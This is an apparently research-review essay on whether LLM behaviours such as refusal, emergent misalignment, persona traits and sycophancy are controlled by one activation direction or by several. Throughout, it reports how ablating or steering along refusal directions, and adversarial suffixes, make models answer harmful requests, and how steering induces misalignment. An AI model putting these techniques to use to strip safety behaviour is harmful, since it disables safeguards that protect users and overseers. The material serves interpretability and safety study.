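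One of their results fits the view less well. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the figure was 4.4%. The component along the direction was zero in both cases, so the guidelines must have reduced harmful answers through some other mechanism. The same guidelines had little effect on Qwen models, so this mechanism may be specific to some model families.

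### Directions that carry over between fine-tuned models

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, to behave harmfully on unrelated questions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from one such model and found that it carried over to other such models. Li, Dai and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Supporters of the one-direction view can reasonably find this more striking than the refusal result, because there is no obvious reason for separate training runs to produce the same direction.

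*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning with a rank-one weight update was also enough to cause emergent misalignment. Such an update changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + ba^\top$, so for any input $x$ the output changes by $(a^\top x)\,b$, which always lies along $b$. Later layers can still turn these changes into ones that span many dimensions.

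In the same paper, adding a fine-tuned-minus-base vector from insecure-code training to the base model Qwen3.5-27B raised the share of coherent harmful answers on a benchmark of harmful requests from 0% to 23%. Vectors from secure fine-tuning, which served as a control, produced no comparable increase, so the effect doesn't come from fine-tuning in general.

When the researchers kept only the part of the vector in the top $k$ directions of variation, harmful answers rose quickly up to about $k = 4$ and levelled off at 10. The model receives a single vector at each steered layer whatever $k$ is, and $k$ only determines how much of the original vector is kept, so this result doesn't mean that control takes ten directions.

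How far the directions converge seems to depend on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues point out that the datasets behind the original result all consist of requests for advice. They trained further models on data in other formats and compared the directions:

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
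| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the similarity to 0.46. That is still far above chance in a space of several thousand dimensions, so the two models share something, but much of the original agreement probably came from a shared format.

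Ablation results support the same conclusion. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction cut this to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. That increase is hard to interpret without a random direction for comparison, but a universal misalignment direction clearly wouldn't produce it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the apparent recovery of misaligned models after a few good examples was largely an effect of response length. If superficial features of the training data can change the behaviour this much, they could also make directions look alike. Even models that share a direction may use different attention heads to produce the behaviour, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines whether they do.

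### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues extended the approach to character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their method prompts a model to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and then to show the opposite. A second model scores the replies and discards any that are incoherent or don't fit the prompt. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of remaining replies. Supporters can argue that refusal isn't a special case, because the same method works for several unrelated traits.

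Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied a version of this method to 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They tested four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) on prompts not used to build the vectors, and ran controls with random directions and shuffled labels. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of training, though the humour vector took much longer to appear than the evil one. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.

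This persistence suggests that the model has a stable direction for each trait. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so they shared about 9% of their squared length. Either that small shared part produces most of the effect, which would fit the one-direction view, or different directions can produce the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that different ways of eliciting a trait all gave effective vectors, but these brought out different aspects of the trait.

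In a related test, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made role vectors reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose, so here too more than one direction can produce the effect. The test used ten random vectors, added at the same strength, as a reference.

### Sparse steering vectors

None of this evidence shows that a few coordinates are enough. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) test that claim in the most detail in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. They took refusal vectors in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, set most of the coordinates to zero, and measured how well the vectors still steered. They chose which coordinates to keep in several ways, including by size, at random, and by sensitivity, meaning how strongly a small change in a coordinate affects the model's choice between the steered and unsteered next word.

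When Cheng and colleagues chose which entries to remove by sensitivity, they could remove about 85% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen 3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B while keeping most of the effect. Choosing by size worked up to about 80%, and choosing at random up to about 40%. They take the random result as a sign that the signal is spread redundantly over many coordinates.

Random vectors are a baseline for judging how surprising it is that a vector still works with 85 to 96% of its entries missing. The largest 15% of a random vector's coordinates hold 56% of its squared length and the largest 4% hold 24%, by the same calculation that gave 44% for the largest 10%. Keeping only the largest 15% of entries therefore gives a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.56}$, or 0.75, with the original vector, even if none of its coordinates is special.

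The next table compares these chance shares with results for the difference of means in Llama 3.2 3B. The middle three columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered when steered away from refusal, on a benchmark not used to choose the coordinates. Without steering, it answered 3.5%. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests that it refused when steered towards refusal, using coordinates chosen by sensitivity.

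| Coordinates kept | Chance share of the largest | Answered: by sensitivity | Answered: by size | Answered: at random | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (all) | 100% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 97% |
| about 1,480 | 92% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 99% |
| about 510 | 59% | 82% | 86% | 67% | 99% |
| about 117 | 23% | 83% | 76% | 28% | 97% |
| about 22 | 6% | 81% | 26% | 38% | 12% |
| 9 | 3% | 83% | 11% | 13% | 5% |

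The share of squared length that each choice would keep by chance can explain most of the gap between keeping a vector's largest coordinates and keeping random ones. Keeping 510 random coordinates leaves about 17% of the squared length, and the model answered 67% of requests. The largest 117 would hold 23% by chance, and with those the model answered 76%. Keeping 117 random coordinates leaves about 4%, and the model answered 28%. The largest 22 would hold 6% by chance, and with those it answered 26%. In both comparisons, the result seems to depend on how much squared length is left, so an effect that survives when only the largest entries are kept is poor evidence that those entries are special.

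Nine coordinates chosen by sensitivity preserved nearly all of the vector's power to suppress refusal, though nine coordinates would hold at most about 3% of its squared length by chance. Some coordinates therefore matter far more than their size suggests. But the same nine almost completely failed to induce refusal, and the model predicted ordinary web text less well with them than with the full vector. They may be coordinates that the whole model depends on, like the outliers that Roh and colleagues zeroed in Qwen3-8B, rather than coordinates for refusal.

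The chance share assumes that the entries follow a bell curve, which fails if the vector contains outliers. Qwen 3 8B still answered 44% of the time when only the largest four or so of 4,096 entries were kept, against 3.5% when as many were chosen at random, although by chance the largest entries would hold only about 1% of the squared length. The share also does not show which coordinates later layers use. For coordinates chosen by sensitivity, a better null control would apply the same selection to random vectors, or to vectors for unrelated behaviours.

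Cheng and colleagues also compared the difference of means with two vectors that they trained to steer refusal. The important coordinates of the three vectors overlapped more than they would by chance, at every level of sparsity. I would expect some of this overlap anyway, because sensitivity depends largely on the layers after the steering point, which all three vectors share. The test also treats every coordinate as equally likely to be chosen, which is unrealistic if a few outliers affect everything.

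*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) goes further, reporting that steering a single coordinate can beat steering a whole block of them. Its coordinates belong to attention heads and feed-forward layers, not the residual stream. The paper tested 32 of the 128 coordinates in an attention head, one at a time. Even if all 32 were equally good, the best score would exceed the average by about two standard deviations of measurement noise, so a result like this needs to be confirmed on a fresh set of questions.

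### Does control by one direction make a behaviour one-dimensional?

The main objection is that controlling a behaviour with one direction shows only that the direction is sufficient, not that the model represents the behaviour in one dimension. Suppose later layers produce a refusal whenever $w \cdot h$ passes some threshold. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ raises $w \cdot h$ by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, so any $v$ with a positive component along $w$, which includes half of all directions, will cause refusal if $\alpha$ is large enough.

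A good direction needs much less strength than a random one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with $w$, so it needs about 64 times the strength of $w$ to produce the same shift along $w$. Models stop giving coherent replies long before that. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, doubling the strength from 2.5 to 5 left only 4 of 313 replies coherent. Successful steering at moderate strength therefore shows that $v$ overlaps substantially with something later layers use. The model could still have separate directions for harmful, impossible and unclear requests, all of which feed into $w$.

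Supporters can accept all of this and reply that $w$ is the one dimension they mean. The best evidence for that reply comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which argues against the single-direction account. The paper computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as human. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to orthogonal. Yet steering along almost any of them had the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests in step. The paper calls this a shared one-dimensional control knob.

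Some of that similarity comes from testing at high strength. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction pushed refusal of both harmful and harmless requests above 90%, which left little room for the directions to differ. The direction for incomplete questions in Qwen 7B was an exception, as it left both refusal rates near 50%, the same as without steering.

Ablation gives the reply better support. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama 3 8B and 87% in Qwen, even though removing the direction for just one kind often had little effect on refusals in general. In Gemma, none of these single-kind directions stopped more than 14% of refusals.

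Both results can hold in a simple model. Let each kind of refusal have a direction $d_i = c + e_i$, where $c$ is common to all kinds, $e_i$ is specific to one, and all these parts are orthogonal and equal in length. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Ablating $d_1$ removes all of $c$ from activations of the first kind, but only half of it from the others. Ablating the average of all 11 directions removes all of $c$ from every kind. If later layers read only $c$, one direction controls refusal even though the activations span 11 or more dimensions.

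Two other findings are consistent with this view. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and found a small core of features common to the different kinds of refusal. Steering with random features had much weaker effects. Cheng and colleagues found that their three refusal vectors worked through largely the same connections in later layers, even though the vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. The connections that carried one vector's effect could carry most of another's, while random sets of twice as many connections carried less than 10%.

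The reply works best for whether a model refuses, and it doesn't settle whether a one-dimensional readout can match a direct probe. Wang and colleagues' failure to control refusals in general contexts is evidence against extending it much further. Even in Joad and colleagues' experiments, the directions changed how the model refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. A score that counts only refusals doesn't distinguish between these replies, so some of the one-dimensionality comes from the score.

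## The view that a behaviour needs several directions

Many researchers think that a behaviour occupies a small subspace with more than one dimension. This can mean that several directions each control the behaviour on their own, or that fully controlling it requires acting on several directions together. Only the second claim contradicts the one-direction view, and it is much harder to demonstrate.

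### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for refusal directions. Their method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a vector $r$ until ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests but barely changes its replies to harmless ones, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The search starts from a random vector and uses the difference of means only to generate the example replies that $r$ should produce.

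Ablating the trained directions did less damage than ablating the difference of means. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference of means cut the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the trained direction cut it to 56.7. Directions other than the difference of means can therefore control refusal with smaller side effects.

To look for more than one dimension, Wollschläger and colleagues trained $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ together, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. They required every combination with non-negative weights to control refusal:

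$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

These combinations fill a cone, which for two vectors is the quarter of a plane between them. Negative weights are excluded because they could work against refusal. Each training step draws random directions from the cone, computes the losses on them and on the $b_i$, and then makes the $b_i$ orthogonal again.

The researchers drew 256 directions from each finished cone, ablated them one at a time and measured how often the model answered harmful requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The worst directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and did so faster in small Qwen models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

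However, a cone can exist even if later layers respond to only one direction $w$. For example, five orthogonal unit vectors can each have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with $w$. Every unit vector in their cone then has a cosine similarity of at least 0.45 with $w$, so it can induce refusal at no more than 2.24 times the strength that $w$ needs. In an $N$-dimensional cone built this way, the minimum is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the one-direction assumption also implies that the cone's least effective directions become weaker as $N$ increases.

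A single $w$ could also explain the ablation results, though less easily. If the refusal signal lies along $w$, ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.45 with $w$ removes only a fifth of it. But ablation removes everything the activation has along $r$, including large components unrelated to refusal. Suppose that $w \cdot h = 5$ and that $h$ also has a constant component of 20 along some direction $e$ orthogonal to $w$. Ablating $r = 0.3w + 0.954e$ lowers $w \cdot h$ from 5 to about −1.2. Without the constant component, $w \cdot h$ would fall only to 4.55. Gradient descent could find directions like this, although the penalty for changing harmless replies should exclude the most damaging ones.

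*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that intervening on a subspace can change behaviour in the intended way by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. A direction found by optimisation therefore needs further evidence that the model uses it without intervention.

### Representational independence

If two directions $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that layer, but later blocks may use the component along $v$ to compute what they write along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by training a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction and tracking both through the network on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

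They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

$$\cos(h, \lambda) = \cos(h_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h, \mu) = \cos(h_{-\lambda}, \mu),$$

where $h_{-\mu}$ is the activation in a run with $\mu$ ablated. In practice, they added the squared differences to the training loss, so the directions they found are only approximately independent. They found several in each model, each independent of the difference of means and of all the directions found before it. Later ones were less effective, but still clearly better than random vectors.

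Their best evidence for several dimensions comes from ablating these directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, each added direction increased the share of harmful requests that the model answered. Ablating four or more increased it further than ablating the difference of means did, though the gains shrank beyond four. Ablating several differences of means from different layers gave no such improvement, so the gain doesn't come simply from ablating more directions.

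They also trained adversarial suffixes to weaken the first independent direction, to check whether text alone can affect it. The suffixes did weaken it, and the model then answered 36% of harmful requests, about as many as when they ablated the direction. This makes it less likely that the direction is a dormant pathway. However, they also trained the suffixes to make the model begin with a compliant reply, so some of the 36% may come from other changes.

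Even so, representational independence doesn't imply separate mechanisms, because it concerns how strongly each direction is present, not what later layers do with it. One direction might track whether a request mentions a weapon and another whether it asks for instructions. The two could pass the test even if a later block combines them into a single refusal signal. The researchers also acknowledge that using the same target replies to train all the directions may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

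### Steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues ask directly how many dimensions control requires. Let $S(k)$ be the success rate with a $k$-dimensional subspace. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if control improves up to $t$ and then levels off:

$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \ \text{ for } k \ge t.$$

Both conditions must hold for inducing the behaviour by adding directions and for suppressing it by ablation. A reply counts as a success only if it shows the intended change and is coherent.

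Only the ablation half of this definition can show that a behaviour needs several dimensions. Adding a fixed combination of five directions is the same as adding their sum, which is a single direction. So if adding works better at $k = 3$ than at $k = 1$, the first direction was a poor choice.

Wang and colleagues built subspaces with $k$ = 1, 2, 3 and 5 from 200 contrasts, using uncentred SVD, centred PCA and K-means. K-means sorts the contrasts into $k$ clusters and uses each cluster's average as a direction, so with $k = 1$ it gives the difference of means. With larger $k$, the K-means subspace still contains the difference of means, because the overall average is a weighted average of the cluster averages.

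They compared two types of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals triggered by safety training, the contrasts were between harmful and harmless prompts. For refusals in general contexts, they took a harmless question and contrasted an answer that refused with one that helped. They then tested ablation on 50 prompts in each of four conditions:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
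- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything

Safety-triggered refusal appeared one-dimensional in both models, because further directions added little. In Llama, K-means and SVD gave effective control but PCA did not, as we would expect if centring had removed the useful direction. PCA worked in Qwen, perhaps because the contrasts varied in how much refusal signal they contained, so some of the variation lay along their average. With only 50 prompts per condition, the standard error is about 7 percentage points at a success rate of 50%, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from a second direction.

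For refusal in general contexts, where even five dimensions weren't enough, the two models failed in different ways.

Ablation changed refusals in Qwen, but the loss of coherence with three or five directions can lower the score even when control over refusal improves. We therefore can't tell from the results at $k$ = 3 and 5 whether Qwen needs more directions. The same loss of coherence appeared at the same sizes with subspaces built from harmful and harmless prompts, so it isn't specific to refusal in general contexts. These subspaces probably include directions that the model needs for ordinary writing.

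In Llama, ablating the general-context subspaces was ineffective in all four conditions. One of those conditions was harmful requests alone, where ablating a single direction from the harmful and harmless prompts does stop refusals. The five-dimensional subspaces therefore missed an effective direction, so at least part of the failure must be due to how the researchers built them.

One likely reason is that the general contrasts were measured at the last token of a finished answer. By then the model has already refused or helped, and its activations may reflect the kind of text it has just read or written more than the decision to refuse. The ablation also covered only the middle third of the layers. If the model has been instructed to refuse everything, attention in later layers can retrieve that instruction again.

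Some evidence suggests that the behaviour itself also differs. The direction from harmful and harmless prompts stopped refusals of harmful requests even when the model had an instruction to refuse them, but it did little when the instruction was to refuse everything. Training a subspace by gradient descent directly on prompts with the refuse-everything instruction would help show whether the direction did little because of how it was constructed. If five trained dimensions also failed, that explanation would be much less plausible.

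### Low-rank subspaces for types of refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, argue that one direction is too few even for a single type of refusal. They studied five types of request: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive, and against platform policy. Each contrast compares the same request under an instruction to follow safety policies strictly and an instruction to be as helpful as possible. They ablated the top one, two or three principal components of one type's contrasts and measured the change in the model's preference between the labels REFUSE and COMPLY, as a difference in log-probability. These are the average sizes of the changes in one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

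| Dimensions ablated | Change for the same type | Change for the other types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

They chose two dimensions as the best compromise, since one had a weak effect and three affected the other types more than the intended one. But they centred the contrasts, so their one-dimensional subspace isn't the difference of means that Arditi and colleagues used to control refusal, which may explain its weak effect. Adding the second dimension also increased the effect on other types more than on the intended type, so much of what it added was common to several types.

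### An implanted bias and a hierarchy of concepts

Nobody fully controls how most behaviours arise in training, so it is hard to know how many dimensions to expect. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, avoided this problem by implanting a bias. They used a system prompt to instruct one copy of Llama 3.2 3B to always name the owl as its favourite animal. They then trained a second copy, without that prompt, to match the first copy's output probabilities on unrelated text, and the second copy acquired the preference.

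The researchers decomposed the resulting change in the model's output log-probabilities into components, from largest to smallest, weighting changes by their effect on the output distribution. The top eight components carried 86% of the bias, measured on four owl-related tokens, but only 51% of the total variance. With a prompt that described the owl without naming it, the figures were 80% and 42%. In both cases, the bias was more concentrated in the leading components than the overall change was.

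These figures describe the model's outputs, so they don't show how many directions someone would have to ablate in the residual stream. The 86% is a ratio of sums in which some terms can be negative, so unlike a share of squared length, it can exceed 100% if the remaining components counteract the bias. A preference that comes from a one-sentence instruction may also be unusually simple. Talaei and colleagues suggest that political framing or demographic stereotypes could involve many more dimensions.

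Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) report a much larger number in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in four models with $d$ between roughly 3,000 and 5,000. For each level, they fitted a matrix that approximates how the model maps the activation for a child, such as Osaka, to the activation for its parent, Japan. They then inverted the matrix, keeping only $k$ dimensions, to obtain one direction for each parent.

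They measured how often the correct parent's direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. They also measured how often subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new parent's made the model favour the new parent. Performance peaked when $k$ was about 150 to 250.

This number of dimensions describes a whole system of concepts rather than a single one. The location hierarchy has 263 entries at the country level, and each parent gets only one direction. The peak also depends partly on the method. Inverting a matrix means dividing by its singular values, so including dimensions with very small singular values amplifies noise. Scores could therefore fall beyond 250 dimensions even if the extra dimensions contained useful information. The result shows that a family of related distinctions can take up a couple of hundred dimensions, but it gives little evidence of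 how many a single choice, such as whether to refuse, takes up.

The subspaces also differed between domains. Directions from one domain often still identified parents in another fairly well, but they were much worse at changing the model's predictions there.

### Several directions or several behaviours?

A behaviour may appear to need several directions only because its name covers several behaviours. The clearest case is sycophancy, which *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates from genuine agreement and divides in two. The paper compares three behaviours: repeating a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), repeating a true one (genuine agreement), and flattering the user (sycophantic praise). Its main experiments used only arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which rules out ignorance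 as the reason for agreeing with a false claim.

One study computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour in each of nine datasets, then took each behaviour's main direction across the datasets. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer.

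Steering then changed each behaviour with little effect on the others. For each steered behaviour, the table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, and the largest change in either of the other two.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
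| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation was weaker but still present on harder questions about common misconceptions, which the researchers didn't limit to ones the model could answer correctly. Steering sycophantic agreement on these questions changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9.

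Praise and agreement do look like different behaviours. The evidence that the two kinds of agreement have separate mechanisms is less convincing, because two simpler features could produce the same results. Suppose a vector $a$ represents agreeing with the user, and an orthogonal vector $t$ represents giving a true answer. If the four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the difference of means for sycophantic agreement points along $a - t$ and the one for genuine agreement along $a + t$. Their cosine similarity is

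$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert t \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2}.$$

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the answer is true, $t$ is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. Once the two features are equally strong, the cosine is 0. This matches the fall from 0.99 to 0.07.

The same two features could explain the selective steering. When the user's claim is false, adding $a - t$ favours repeating it, because doing so is both agreement and an untrue answer. When the claim is true, the two effects cancel. The experiments therefore support two dimensions for agreement, but the model may have one mechanism for agreeing and another for truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

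Separate directions for the components of sycophancy also explain why a single sycophancy vector has often worked in earlier research. A difference of means computed from mixed examples overlaps with each component's direction, so adding it can increase all the components at once. Successful steering with one vector therefore doesn't show that the label covers only one behaviour.

Nearly orthogonal directions can have largely the same effect, so distinct directions do not necessarily correspond to distinct behaviours. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two of them had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but steering with them moved the model's behaviour along one shared axis of agency.

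Refusal shows both patterns. Joad and colleagues found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along almost any of them raised refusals in general. Sharma and colleagues found something similar with ablation. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the subspace for one type of request changed the model's preference by 4.1 on that type and by 3.7 on the others. The average overlap between types was 0.67, on a scale from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones, even after removing the two directions most closely related to the choice between refusing and complying. In Gemma 2 9B the overlap was only 0.27, but the effects on other types were still nearly as large as on the intended one. Judged by these changes in preference, the five types behave more like one behaviour than five. But preference here covers only the choice between two labels, so it can't detect differences in what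 the model would write next.

Some smaller experiments suggest that refusal divides into separate behaviours. In *experiments on refusal shape in llms*, ablating a direction from safety-related prompts made a model accept harmful requests but not policy-related ones. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports two orthogonal directions for two categories of harm, but does not establish that the two have different causes. A direction's failure to transfer is weak evidence of separate behaviours. Joad and colleagues' single-kind directions often transferred poorly too, yet one mixed direction stopped most refusals. The safety direction may likewise have captured only part of something that safety and policy refusals share.

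The same question applies to the concept cones. Harmful requests cover many topics, so the independent directions that the researchers ablated together in Gemma 2 2B might each matter for different requests. Wollschläger and colleagues found some evidence for this when they sampled several directions from that model's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few samples, this worked better than using one fixed direction and keeping the best of the same number of randomly varied replies, but the advantage disappeared with more samples. If different directions work on different topics, refusal may be a group of behaviours that each need only one direction. Finding that requests on a single topic still require several directions at once would be much better evidence that one behaviour can need several dimensions.

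## The view that the signal is spread across many dimensions

Some researchers doubt that small subspaces capture much of what matters in a model's activations, and they make two separate claims. One is that a behavioural signal is spread over so many dimensions that no small subspace holds most of it. The other is that the signal lies in directions along which activations hardly vary, so principal component analysis misses it. Neither claim implies the other, because a signal can lie along a single low-variance direction or be spread evenly over the fifty directions of highest variance.

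### Why a low-variance direction can matter

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of the same input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). The network classified both correctly on new inputs, and its last layer read out both in the same way. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, while the hard one explained only around 5%. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost none for the hard one.

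Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first, and training it on the hard one first narrowed the gap. The rest arose because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, and mixing them spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. A behaviour that is hard to compute could therefore have a faint, spread-out signal, but we can't tell from the experiment which behaviours are hard for a language model to compute.

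In a real language model, discarding low-variance directions makes predictions much worse. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's activations in the middle blocks onto their top principal components and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Keeping 256 of the 768 components preserved about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 145. Keeping eight preserved about 95% and raised it to 3,441. These percentages are less surprising given that two components held 90% of the variance after block 3. If those two mostly reflect massive activations, the last 0.1% could include much of the ordinary variation between tokens.

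Salfati also compared the top 128 principal components of Mistral 7B with the 128 directions that best predicted the final block's output, and found a 4% overlap. If overlap here means shared squared length, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by 3.1% on average. The result therefore suggests that a direction's variance is nearly unrelated to its usefulness for prediction, but doesn't show that useful directions avoid high variance.

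### Concept directions in 17 models

The stronger conclusion is the one that Acharya and colleagues defend, and they came to it after another hypothesis failed. Park, Choe and Veitch had proposed measuring angles between concepts after rescaling the space by the variance of the unembedding's output vectors. Acharya and colleagues expected this rescaling to help carry a concept direction from one language to another. The usual method finds the rotation $Q$ that best matches the two languages' vectors. Their version used

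$$v_{\text{target}} = \Sigma_{\text{target}}^{1/2}\, Q^\top\, \Sigma_{\text{source}}^{-1/2}\, v_{\text{source}},$$

where each $\Sigma$ describes how one language's output vectors vary.

The control used fake versions of $\Sigma$ with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 68 combinations of 17 models and four language pairs, the real version beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the fake version 51.0%. Using the real eigenvectors made no measurable difference, and the rescaling barely helped.

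They then asked where concept directions lie among those eigenvectors. The main experiment used 27 word-level concepts: ten verb forms, seven semantic relations, six grammatical relations and four pairs of languages. Each had between 4 and 228 word pairs, and its direction was the difference of means at the final layer. With $\gamma(w)$ for the output vector of token $w$, the matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_w \gamma(w)\gamma(w)^\top + \tau I,$$

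where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Adding $v$ to the final activation changes the score of token $w$ by roughly $\gamma(w) \cdot v$, so $v^\top \Sigma v$ is roughly the average squared change in score. A low-variance direction in this sense is one with little direct effect on which token comes next.

Going from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, let $C(k)$ be the share of a concept direction's squared length in the first $k$ eigenvectors and $V(k)$ their share of the variance. Two scores summarise the curve of $C$ against $V$:

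- The Gini deviation is the area under the curve minus ½. It is 0 if the two shares rise together and approaches −0.5 if the direction lies entirely in the low-variance tail.
- The spectral centre of mass is the value of $V$ at which $C$ reaches one half.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 2, 1 and 1, so that $V$ is 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. A random direction has on average a quarter of its squared length on each eigenvector, so $C$ is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Its spectral centre of mass is 0.8 and its Gini deviation is −0.2. A random direction therefore scores as tail-heavy because half of the eigenvectors hold only a fifth of the variance.

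The mean Gini deviation of the real concepts was −0.282, and it was negative in all 17 models. The mean spectral centre of mass was 0.926 for concepts and 0.758 for random directions. So on average, half of a concept direction's squared length lay in directions that together accounted for about 7% of the variance, compared with about 24% for a random direction. The pattern was the same for 15 other semantic categories and for eight ways of constructing $\Sigma$.

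### How much of the pattern random directions explain

Random directions had Gini deviations between −0.16 and −0.28 in these models. Concepts averaged 0.082 lower than random directions, so random directions account for roughly 70% of the concepts' deviation of −0.282. The paper's p-value of $3.8 \times 10^{-9}$ comes from a test against zero, which random directions would also pass.

The revised abstract gives the more informative result as well: concepts lay further into the tail than norm-matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models. (Matching the norms changes nothing, because both scores ignore a vector's length.) The models differ a good deal, as the spectral centres of mass of six of them show:

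| Model | Concepts | Random directions | Concepts further into the tail, by Gini deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.000 | 0.735 | yes |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.000 | 0.783 | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.927 | 0.849 | yes |
| Mistral 7B | 0.908 | 0.792 | no |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.771 | 0.771 | no |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 | no |

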